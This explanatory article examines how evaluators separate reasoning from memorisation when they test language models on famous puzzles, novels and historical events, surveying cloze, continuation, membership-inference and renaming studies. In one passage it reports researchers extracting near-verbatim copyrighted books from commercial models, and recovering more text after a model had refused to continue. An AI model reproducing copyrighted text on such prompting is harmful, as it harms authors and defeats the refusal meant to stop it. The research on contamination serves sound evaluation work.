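# Separating Reasoning from Recall in Evaluations Built on Famous History, Literature and Puzzles

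## Why a famous scenario is a poor test of reasoning

The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle dates back to at least the ninth century. A farmer must get all three across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If he isn't there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings, and the hard part is seeing that he can bring something back. He takes the goat over, returns empty, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns empty, and takes the goat over again.

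In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle (2024) gave language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) a version of the river-crossing puzzle in which the boat has three secure, separate compartments, so the farmer can load everything and cross once. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the original puzzle's seven-crossing solution, although Claude 3 Opus had the goat travel "in one compartment". Meta's Llama 3 70B attempted the original solution but left the goat with the cabbage. The seven-crossing plan still gets everything across uneaten, but Williams and Huckle had asked for an efficient way across. The plan only makes sense if the farmer can take just one item per trip, and the altered text has no such rule, so a model that gives this plan is recalling the familiar puzzle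 instead of working from the text.

Evaluators like to test models on historical battles, famous novels and classic puzzles because the scenarios are rich and the answers are already settled. Because those answers already exist, the model may have seen them in training. A good score on any test built on well-known material can therefore come from reasoning or from recall, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

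### How a famous scenario gets into a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text: web pages, books, encyclopedias, news, computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. For a passage of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training adjusts the weights to lower

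$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Later stages of training, on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, shape how the model responds. Most of what it can tell anyone about Waterloo or *Pride and Prejudice* comes from the first stage.

A passage that occurs a thousand times in the training text counts a thousand times in training. Developers filter out duplicates, but their filters mostly miss retellings, and famous material consists largely of retellings. Waterloo appears in campaign histories, biographies of Napoleon and Wellington, encyclopedia entries, wargame manuals and students' essays on what Napoleon should have done. An old novel appears in full and also in plot summaries, study guides, criticism and film reviews.

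Riddles may be the worst case, because people publish them together with the solution and an argument about it. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 30,526 questions, 69,546 answers and 264,562 comments by June 2026 on a single website, Puzzling Stack Exchange, where hobbyists set one another puzzles. They recovered an answer that the puzzle's author had accepted for 23,777 of the questions. Most general-purpose models also draw on much the same sources, as Williams and Huckle noted, so a puzzle familiar to one model is probably familiar to its rivals.

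Repetition of a text leaves traces that an evaluator can observe, for example by asking a model to complete the text from its opening words. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words in each of thirty riddles from the internet and asked for the rest word for word. All nine completed the riddle about an echo that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost exactly, but there were other riddles that no model could complete.

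### From contamination to recall

Contamination and memorization are different problems, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Contamination* means that the training data contains a test item, its source or a discussion of its answer. *Memorization* means that a model's weights store particular texts or facts from training, word for word or in substance. *Recognition* means identifying which known story, event or puzzle a scenario comes from. *Recall* means producing an answer from stored knowledge of the source rather than from the information given. *Reasoning* has many senses in philosophy and psychology, but for judging a test it is enough to define it as deriving the answer from the information and rules stated in the scenario.

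A text can be in the training data without a model memorizing it, and a model can recognize a scenario without answering from memory. The riddles that no model could complete also came from the internet, so they were very likely in the training data, yet the models had not stored their wording. GPT-4 Turbo plainly recognized the river crossing, since its answer contrasted the new boat with the traditional one that holds a single item, but it still used the new boat's compartments. So evidence that a model could have remembered an answer isn't enough to show that it did.

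*Surface details* are the names, places, dates, wording and symbols that can change without changing the correct answer. The *underlying structure* is the set of facts, relations and rules that determine that answer. In the river puzzle, the wolf is a surface detail. Storytellers have used a fox, a goose and some corn, or a panther, a pig and some porridge, and the farmer still needs seven crossings. The boat's capacity is part of the structure. In some African versions the boat carries two items, so three crossings are enough. Structural changes are easy to miss partly because they can be very short, like the one Williams and Huckle made with a short sentence about compartments.

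### Two directions of error

Recall raises a score when the remembered answer is still right and lowers it when the answer has changed. The second half of the riddle experiment is the best evidence that the same memory can do both. Fascendini and colleagues changed a few words in each riddle to make a twin without the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the twin he rides out on Monday, simply because one night has passed. The nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the twins.

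Fascendini and colleagues then compared these answers with how closely each model had reproduced each riddle's text. Where the reproduction was one standard deviation closer, the odds of a correct answer were 43% higher on the riddle and 24% lower on its twin. This is a correlation, since nobody removed a riddle from the training data and trained the model again. Still, differences in model ability or riddle difficulty do not easily explain why the odds moved in opposite directions, and the analysis allowed for both kinds of difference.

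Memorization doesn't make the second error inevitable either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97.7% on the riddles to 34.6% on the twins, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) gave the downward error its name. A model makes this error when it confidently reproduces a stock solution that no longer fits.

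A hundred adults who tried the same items showed the reverse pattern, scoring 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the twins. This comparison needs some care because Fascendini and colleagues dropped the trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so the people had much less to recall than the models did.

Both errors matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can plan, judge or advise in a new situation. Suppose a foreign ministry tests a model on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the model recommends a naval blockade over an air strike. Kennedy chose the blockade, the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and many books explain why the choice was wise. The model could have reached its recommendation by reasoning through the options or by recalling Kennedy's choice, and the answer would look the same, so the ministry may trust it too much. If the model was only recalling,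 it could recommend a naval blockade again in a similar standoff where the weapons arrive by air and a blockade would not stop them.

A model can also carry over facts from the case it remembers. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host (who knows where the prize is) opens a losing door, and the contestant does better to switch. Williams and Huckle wrote a version in which the host offers a switch without opening a door, so switching gains nothing. The five models whose answers they printed, including GPT-4 Turbo, all advised switching, and all based their advice on the host revealing what was behind a door. A model that makes this kind of mistake applies the wrong lesson and also describes events that didn't happen.

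A famous scenario can also make a model look less able than it is. A model that recites the seven crossings of the classic river-crossing puzzle may still be able to work out that three items fit in three compartments, if the question doesn't prompt it to recall the familiar answer.

Recall is not a fault in itself. Doctors diagnose partly by remembering earlier patients, lawyers argue from precedent, and a chess player who worked out every opening from scratch would run out of time. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that if nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, it is statistically sound to expect one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given needed a trick. The reply seems right about the test, though it doesn't show that the habit causes problems on ordinary riddles. Recall matters to an evaluator because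 it affects what a score shows. A high score on the classic river crossing is excellent evidence that a model can answer that puzzle, but much weaker evidence that it could plan a crossing nobody has written about.

### Two kinds of variant

To separate recall from reasoning, evaluators change the item and see how the answers change. An *answer-preserving variant* is a changed version whose correct answer is the same, or the same after renaming. It is a *disguise* if it removes or replaces the identifying details but keeps the structure. If a disguise works, it should reduce a model's accuracy only slightly if the model was reasoning, and more if it was relying on recall. Replacing the wolf, goat and cabbage in the river-crossing puzzle with a fox, goose and corn would be a poor disguise, because that version is also famous.

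An *answer-changing variant* resembles the original but has a different correct answer. The evaluator wants the model to recognize the source, or at least doesn't mind, because the remembered answer is now a specific, identifiable mistake. For example, a model that answers seven crossings when the boat has three compartments is repeating the original puzzle's answer rather than making a random error.

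Evaluators can use the two together, as *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does. One of its puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same color, and they can't. The counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the third by two, which shifts every remainder by the same amount, so the remainders stay different. If only one color were left, the other two counts would both be zero and have equal remainders.

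Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. The purple and yellow chameleons can then pair off, everyone turns maroon, and the answer becomes yes. This answer-changing variant is much easier than the original. They then moved the easy version to a new setting, with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who convert one another in the same way. The football version is an answer-preserving variant of the easy chameleon puzzle. Across 64 puzzles changed in these two steps, all nine models tested, from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o3, did better in the new setting than on the edited text of the famous puzzle. At least some of the failures on the edited text therefore came from its resemblance to the original, not from an inability to solve the easy problem.

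The chameleon puzzle also shows why a right answer isn't always a sign of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the easy version, but it did so by applying the remainder argument from the hard version and finding that the argument no longer ruled the outcome out. That doesn't prove the outcome is possible, and its response didn't include the obvious pairing.

Newer models often cope with altered river crossings. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle as "among the most heavily represented reasoning problems in training data" and adds weights to it. The traveler weighs 60 kg, the wolf and goat 10 kg each, and the cabbage 1 kg. There is also a 1 kg dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held. The raft holds 70 kg, so they can't all cross together at 77 kg. The traveler can take the goat first, at exactly 70 kg, return alone, and then take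 the wolf, cabbage and dove at 67 kg, for a total of three crossings. Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, each at its highest thinking level, averaged 0.796 out of 1. The scoring gave partial credit for intermediate steps, so the average is not the share of fully correct answers, but it suggests the models did more than recite the standard seven-crossing solution.

An altered puzzle can become familiar too. Williams and Huckle published the three-compartment version together with its answer. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) includes a worked solution that takes everything across in one trip, and Gomez Wannaz (2025) reused the puzzle in Spanish in *ICL Optimized Fragility*. A model trained since then could also give the one-crossing answer from memory. Williams and Huckle warned that developers might one day train on their questions and so spoil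 them as a test.

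## Finding out whether a model already knows the source

An evaluator who wants to use a famous story or battle can first check whether the model knows it. The most direct check would be to search the training data, but most developers don't publish theirs, so evaluators usually have to rely on the model's output. They can blank out a name in a passage and ask for it, ask which book the passage comes from, ask for the words that follow, or ask how the story ends. If they can see the probability the model gives each word, they can also use membership inference to estimate whether the text was in the training data. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same book.

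### Filling in a missing name

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested models with a *name cloze*, a fill-in-the-blank exercise for novels. They picked passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, and replaced that name with a blank. The model received the passage, two solved examples and an instruction to answer with a single name even if it was unsure. Each book's score was the share of its 100 passages for which the model gave the right name.

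One item comes from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, with a man's name removed. After two or three heavy rains, the man and his family take seed-yams, hoes and machetes to the farm and start planting. The yams suggest West Africa, but that leaves many possible names. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", probably not by luck. It may not have memorized this particular sentence, since remembering that the novel is about a yam farmer named Okonkwo would be enough to answer. The item is evidence that the model knows the book, which is usually what an evaluator wants to find out.

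GPT-4 also filled in "Kate" correctly in a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*. This is weaker evidence, since Kate is a common name and a model that had never seen the book would sometimes guess it. The score therefore needs a correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows a fraction $m$ of the names and guesses the others with success rate $g$. Its score is

$$s = m + (1-m)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

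Chang and colleagues estimated the guessing rate in two ways. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right for 0.6% of the passages. One of the researchers also took the test using only the passages and got nothing right. GPT-4 scored 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 61.4%, and the full formula gives 61.8%, so correcting for guessing barely changes the score.

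But a model may guess better than that from the period, the setting and the other people in the scene. A safer estimate of the guessing rate is the model's own score on similar text that it is unlikely to know. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses a version of this correction for next-token prediction, subtracting average accuracy on obscure texts from accuracy on a famous one.

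That correction can wipe out a high score. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o passages from the December 2020 and April 2025 versions of about 200 Wikipedia articles. The later versions postdate the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. GPT-4o filled in 80.3% of the missing names in both sets. The passages could contain several names, which makes guessing easier, and a new version of an article often repeats facts from the old one, so the score on the later versions isn't all guesswork. Still, the test could not distinguish the old text from the new.

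GPT-4o correctly filled in 61.2% of the names in passages from 2020 scientific papers and 50.0% in passages from papers published after its cutoff. With a guessing rate of 50%, the formula gives an estimate that the model knew 22% of the names, about twice the 11-point gap. However, the gap could be due to chance, because each group had only about 100 passages.

Models score much higher on the name cloze when the book is widely read. Chang and colleagues ran it on 571 works of fiction with GPT-4 and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter novel, but averaged 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. For older books, the scores closely followed how often phrases from the book turned up in web searches. Both models are long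 out of date, and these scores don't measure how much a current model knows.

Google's BERT, an even older model, provides a useful check on the method. It scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Chang and colleagues then looked in BookCorpus, a collection of supposedly unpublished books that Google had used to train BERT, and found the novel there.

To study the wrong answers, they also collected character names typical of the tenth of the books that GPT-4 had memorized best, and equally many typical of the tenth it had memorized least. When GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo got a name wrong in one of the remaining books, the wrong name was nearly four times as likely to come from the most memorized books as from the least memorized. Memorized books can therefore affect a model's answers about other books, including ones that were not in its training data.

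Whether knowing a book raises a model's score depends on the question. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 250-word passages and asked for the year of publication, a fact about the whole book that a model can remember. Its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. They also asked how much time passes within a passage, which depends mostly on the passage itself. GPT-4's answers agreed somewhat better with human readings for the books it knew best than for those it knew least (a rank correlation of 0.50 against 0.27), but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom 20%.

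### Naming the source

A more direct test is to show the model a passage and ask for the title and author. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, did this with passages from 20 English-language books, and counted an answer as correct only if both the title and the author were right. They used the English originals, the official Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and new machine translations into Sesotho, Yoruba, Maithili, Malagasy, Setswana and Tahitian. They had searched for published translations of the books into those six languages and found none. They also ran a name cloze on the same material. GPT-4o's results were:

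| Version of the passage | Title and author correct | Missing name correct |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Official translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New translations | 69.4% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen the books in Tahitian or Sesotho, so it must have connected the translations with something it had learned in another language. Translating a famous story is therefore a poor way to hide it. An audio version of GPT-4o still named up to 75.5% of the sources when it heard the English passages read aloud.

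The gap between the two columns shows the risk of using only one test. On the new translations, the name cloze alone would suggest that GPT-4o hardly knew the books. Part of the gap arises because the passage still contained the character's name, a strong clue, when the model had to identify the book (the next section covers replacing such names). Recognizing a book is also easier than supplying a missing word from it.

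A model can also name the right source by guessing. Srivastava and colleagues ran the same tests on books from 2024, where accuracy was close to zero, and took this as the level of chance. But when the models named the wrong source, it was usually another popular book. A model that often answers with bestsellers will sometimes be right about a bestseller by luck, but it can't be right this way about a book published after its training, so the control on new books would not detect these lucky guesses. Such guesses are unlikely to explain a score of 92.3%, but they could matter for a weak model tested on only a few very famous works.

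### Continuing a passage

In a continuation test, the model is given the beginning of a passage and asked to continue it. The evaluator compares the output with the original and counts a positive if the match is too long to be a coincidence. The threshold is a matter of judgment. Janicki and colleagues asked for continuations of about 37 tokens and required 20 of them to match in order. Six models from 2023 and 2024 almost never managed this on Wikipedia articles or scientific papers, whether the text dated from before or after their training cutoffs.

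In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of thirteen books they could recover from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

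Most other combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less, but a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that came from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words. None of the four models got past the opening lines of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, or of the control, a novel from July 2025 that was too recent for any of them to have learned.

The figures don't rank the models by how much they had memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is especially misleading because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Further attempts recovered more, so the refusal didn't mean the model had memorized nothing more.

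When a test consists of short texts such as riddles, asking a model to continue them can help show whether recall contributes to its overall score. Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the share of riddles a model completed almost word for word and its accuracy on the riddles, though stronger models may simply be better at both.

### Predicting the ending

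An evaluator can also describe how a story begins and ask how it ends. The answer doesn't have to match the source's wording, so the test can pick up what a model has learned from reviews, summaries and film versions. The result is positive if the answer contains correct details that the beginning doesn't imply.

Many endings are easy to predict without knowledge of the source. A model can predict from the genre alone that a romantic comedy will end with a wedding. It can also predict the winner of a battle from a description that gives one side twice as many men. A more specific prediction is better evidence. If the evaluator describes the morning of Waterloo without names or any mention of the Prussians, and the model predicts that an allied army will arrive from the east late in the afternoon, the prediction would be hard to explain without knowledge of Waterloo.

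Supplying the title can also change the result. A model may give a book's ending when prompted with the title but fail to identify the book from a summary. If the real test won't mention the title, checking with the title overstates the risk that the model will rely on recall.

### Using the model's probabilities

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probabilities a model assigns to the words in its training texts, so a text it was trained on should get higher probabilities than one it wasn't. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple and influential method called Min-K% Prob, based on the idea that a text outside the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities.

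The evaluator feeds in the text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token. The next step is to keep only the least likely tokens, 20% of them in Shi and colleagues' experiments, and average their log probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x_i\in L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $L$ is the set of least likely tokens. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and the model gives the two least likely ones probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. With natural logarithms the score is about −3.9. If the model had seen the passage many times, those two might get 0.3 and 0.5, for a score of about −0.95. A score above some threshold counts as a positive. To choose the threshold for books, Shi and colleagues used excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 that first came out in 2023.

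A common measure of such a test is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Min-K% Prob reached 0.88 on the book excerpts with a version of GPT-3 and averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia pages across five open models.

The Wikipedia figure is hard to interpret because the seen pages were from before 2017 and the unseen ones described events from 2023 onward. A page about a new event is full of unfamiliar names and facts, which a model would give low probability in any wording. When Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the pages, the average AUC only fell from 0.72 to 0.71. The method may therefore have been detecting unfamiliar events as much as unseen text. That might not matter to someone testing knowledge of famous events, but it makes a positive result weaker evidence that a given page was in the training data.

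Plain writing causes false alarms too. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text made up of common words as seen. Methods that use much more compute have also had limited success. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many comparison models to work out what a seen text should look like, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Famous passages should be easier to detect, because Shi and colleagues found that detection improves when a text occurs more often in the training data.

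The bigger obstacle for most evaluators is that closed models often return few token probabilities or none. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4 returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step of its own output, and Claude 3 returned no probabilities at all. A top-20 list is little help to a method that relies on the least likely tokens.

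One workaround is to ask the model for the next word many times and count how often it gives the right one. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, did this for every word of a text, giving partial credit for words of similar meaning. They also compared the estimates when other seen or unseen texts came first. They tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on short Wikipedia excerpts. With the threshold set so that 5% of unseen texts raised a false alarm, the method caught 42.0% of seen texts on average, but only 22.1% with Claude 4.5 Haiku. This is much better than chance, but the method still misses more than half of the seen texts and needs hundreds of queries per excerpt.

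### Screening a set of stories

No single test covers everything, so a careful evaluator runs several. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 stories partway through, had language models play the characters from that point, and compared the results with what the author had written. A model that knew the original could have followed it from memory, so the researchers screened every story with all six models that would play the characters: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus.

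Zhang and colleagues asked each model to identify the work from its first 300 words, fill in a character's name missing from a 50-word passage, continue a 60-word excerpt word for word, and predict the ending from the title and a summary of the setup. They also gave it the title, author and place of publication and asked whether it knew the story. They scored each continuation by the number of four-word sequences it shared with the original and by the length of the longest match. They kept a story only if no test produced evidence that any model knew the text.

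Zhang and colleagues reviewed every flagged result by hand and concluded that none showed memory of a text. Some of the missing names were easy to guess. Scripts use the same kind of heading for every scene, so a model can get a heading right by copying the pattern. Other flags came from technical faults and disappeared when the team reran the test. The team replaced one story because any model could guess its missing names, but kept scripts with conventional endings, reasoning that a model can predict such endings without having memorized them.

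Some review of the flagged results is unavoidable at this scale. Forty stories, six models and five tests make 1,200 results, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about a dozen false flags. But reviewers who expect false alarms can also explain away a real one. That risk was small here because half of the stories came out in 2026 and the other half were unpublished scripts. The same explanations would deserve much more suspicion if the stories were classic novels.

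### When the tests find nothing

A positive result on one of these tests, after correcting for guessing, is good evidence that the model knows the source. A negative result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have refused to answer, as GPT-4.1 did, or the question may have been a poor prompt for what it knows.

The test may also have missed other kinds of memory, because continuation tests detect only exact wording. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because nothing in its output matched the novel closely for long enough. Yet in that output the Others, the novel's icy creatures, came out of the trees and cut down the young knight Ser Waymar, much as they do in the book. Ahmed and colleagues saw names, themes and turns of plot reappear in this way with all four models, though they didn't measure how often.

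Models mostly know battles in this way, because they learn about them from many retellings. A model has many chances to learn that the Prussians reached Waterloo in the afternoon, but may see any particular sentence about it only a few times. If asked to continue a paragraph from one history of the battle, the model could easily fail, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the battle was safe to use.

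For a historical scenario, it makes more sense to give the model the exact description that the real test will use and ask which event it is and what happened next. The evaluator should ask several times and in different ways, because a model may recognize the event in one run and miss it in another. If it names Waterloo in even one run out of twenty, the description is recognizable.

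## Replacing the names in well-known stories

If a model already knows a story, evaluators can drop the story or disguise it. They usually disguise fiction by renaming the characters and leaving the plot and dialogue unchanged. They can then ask the same questions about both versions and compare the scores.

### Changing every form of a name

Most characters go by several names. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet is also Lizzy and Eliza. "Miss Bennet" usually means her older sister Jane, but Lady Catherine uses it for Elizabeth. A simple search-and-replace would miss some of these names and could give both sisters the same name. The evaluator also has to rename houses such as Longbourn and Pemberley, remove the book's title, and make the same changes in the questions and answers.

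*STAGE* (2026), a test built on 151 English and Chinese film screenplays, shows how much work replacing names takes. The researchers grouped the names that referred to the same character, and reviewers picked out those that could identify the film. Each character got a new name of the same form and language. Fictional places, organizations and objects also got new names, but family terms, dates and any real places that mattered to an answer stayed the same. A program then replaced the names, longest first, so that it handled a full name before the first name inside it.

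Some clues to the original remained after the renaming. In the researchers' example from *August: Osage County*, Violet Weston became Vivian but kept her surname. The reference answer to one question still mentions Beverly, her husband in the original, which suggests his name stayed in the script too.

If a new name changes a character's gender but the pronouns stay the same, the story can be hard to follow. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that swaps the gendered words in classic novels, found this with a "he" called Elizabeth. A test with mismatches like this would measure confusion as well as memory. Renaming also doesn't work for every question. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models notice mock politeness, dropped 17 of 525 items because the answer depended on a name or the researchers couldn't fix a problem with the replacement.

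### What still gives the story away

New names hide a source only partly, as Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, found when they asked models to name the source of excerpts from television shows, films and novels. They published a revised version in 2026 under the title *Beyond Math*, with results for three models from 2024. It compares three ways of replacing names: neutral labels such as P0 and P1, other English names (Sheldon becomes Andrew), and Chinese names (Sheldon becomes Jie Zhang). The models named the correct source this often:

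| Names in the excerpt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Neutral labels | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Other English names | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Chinese names | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Jiang and Ferraro concluded that Chinese names worked best for every model, but neutral labels did slightly better with Llama. Even with Chinese names, GPT-4o recognized two in every five excerpts.

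Longer excerpts are harder to disguise by changing the names. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o named the source of 26% of renamed excerpts when it saw 25 words, 52% when it saw 100 words, and 74% when it saw whole excerpts, which averaged 342 words. With the original names, it scored 96% at every length. Replacing other distinctive terms but keeping the names made no difference. When GPT-4o explained its guesses, it often cited what the characters talked about, the setting or the style of humor. These explanations don't always show how a model reached its answer, but all of these clues remain when the names are changed.

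A model can recognize a story from its plot alone. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze", the killer is a racehorse, and few other mysteries end that way. Famous lines can also identify a story. The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, which begins "It is a truth universally acknowledged", contains no names to replace. An evaluator could reword such lines, but that would also change the style, which matters if the questions are about tone or character.

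### How far scores fall

Jiang and Ferraro then used Chinese names to see how much renaming affects six existing tests of how well models understand characters. The tests ask a model to:

- guess which character speaks each line of a television scene
- link all the words in a film script that refer to the same character (coreference)
- answer a question by finding the words in a scene from *Friends* (FriendsQA)
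- summarize a television episode
- find the words that refer to the culprit in an episode of the crime series *CSI*
- choose the personality trait that a passage from a novel shows

The table gives each model's score with the original names and then with the new ones. Higher is better, but the tests use different measures, so a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on every test.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
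|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing speakers | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Coreference | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| FriendsQA | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Summaries | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Finding the culprit | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Personality | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

Every score fell, and GPT-4o's score at guessing speakers fell the most. It dropped 46.2 points by these figures, though the paper's abstract gives 45.2 and its introduction 45.8. Jiang and Ferraro take the falls as evidence that the models rely by default on word-for-word memory of the scripts. This conclusion is too strong, at least for guessing speakers, because a model can also guess them well from knowledge of what the characters are like.

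### Why guessing speakers is a special case

One of the paper's examples is a scene from *The Big Bang Theory* in which two couples argue about a relationship test. Labels replace the four speakers' names, but the dialogue still mentions Leonard and Penny. A careful reader who has never seen the show can work out who each speaker is. One speaker remembers sending Leonard to deal with a possum in a closet, and another replies, "I killed his Chewbacca slippers." The second speaker must be Leonard, and Leonard's partner must be Penny. That leaves Sheldon and Amy. The word "his" shows that the slippers belong to a man, so their owner is Sheldon.

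The last step depends on a single pronoun and on knowing that Sheldon is a man's name. Without them, a fan could still recognize Sheldon by the way he talks, but a newcomer would have to guess. If Sheldon has an unfamiliar Chinese name, a model loses the clue from his gender and everything it knows about him, including his personality, friends and habits as well as memorized lines. We can't tell from a fall in the score which of these the model was using.

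Jiang and Ferraro tried to make up for the lost knowledge by giving the models short character descriptions written by GPT-4. These made little difference overall. In the 2024 version, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.7% to 26.4% when the characters had neutral labels, but lowered it from 34.2% to 24.1% when they had other English names. The descriptions may have been too thin. One describes Monica from *Friends* as responsible, caring and organized, which would fit many characters and leaves out her job and her brother. A model that can't identify a speaker from this might be able to do so from a page of detail.

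In a small human check, the paper also had three people answer 100 multiple-choice items with the original names and then the same items with new names. Two had never watched the show, and their scores went from 46.2% to 47.1% and from 60.7% to 58.0%. The third, who knew the show, went from 86.6% to 84.4%. Jiang and Ferraro give the largest change as 2.2 points, but the second person's scores differ by 2.7. None of the three thought the new names had made any item unsolvable, and after seeing the correct answers, they agreed that the new names had not changed any correct answer or made it ambiguous.

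This support for the method is weaker than it looks, because everyone saw the original names first and could have remembered their earlier answers or worked out who the renamed characters were. The models had no such first round. With the original names, the person who knew the show scored at least 25 points higher than the others, which does indicate how much that knowledge helps.

The human check also suggests that lost knowledge isn't the whole explanation. The two newcomers scored about 50% on the renamed items, while the models scored about 30% in the main test. Items in the human check had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If the models had the same number of options, they barely beat chance, even though the scenes contained clues that people could use. Three people are too few to settle this, especially since the order of the rounds favored them.

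### What the smaller falls show

Tests in which the passage contains the answer are better evidence about whether a model is reading the passage. On FriendsQA, where a model only has to find the right words in the scene, replacing the names lowered scores by 2.8 to 5.7 points. A model that answered mainly from memory of *Friends* should have lost much more. But scores were low even with the original names, so renaming did not cause most of the errors.

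The drops in coreference scores, which range from 8.4 to 12.8 points, are harder to interpret. The 2026 version says the new names kept each character's gender. But GPT-4o's scores on this test are identical to those in the 2024 version, which used Chinese names of the opposite gender, and the 2026 appendix still pairs Monica with Bojing, a man's name. If the pronouns stayed the same, "she" would refer to a character with a man's name. That would make coreference harder for any reader, even one who had never heard of the film.

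The *CSI* result has a similar problem. Jiang and Ferraro replaced only the names of the main characters, who in *CSI* are the investigators. The culprits, who usually appear in one episode, kept their names. A model that had memorized the culprit's name could still have given it, although it might not have recognized the episode without the investigators' names. The new names also hid the fact that Grissom and his colleagues are investigators and so are unlikely suspects. That fact is useful background knowledge, which is different from having memorized the solution.

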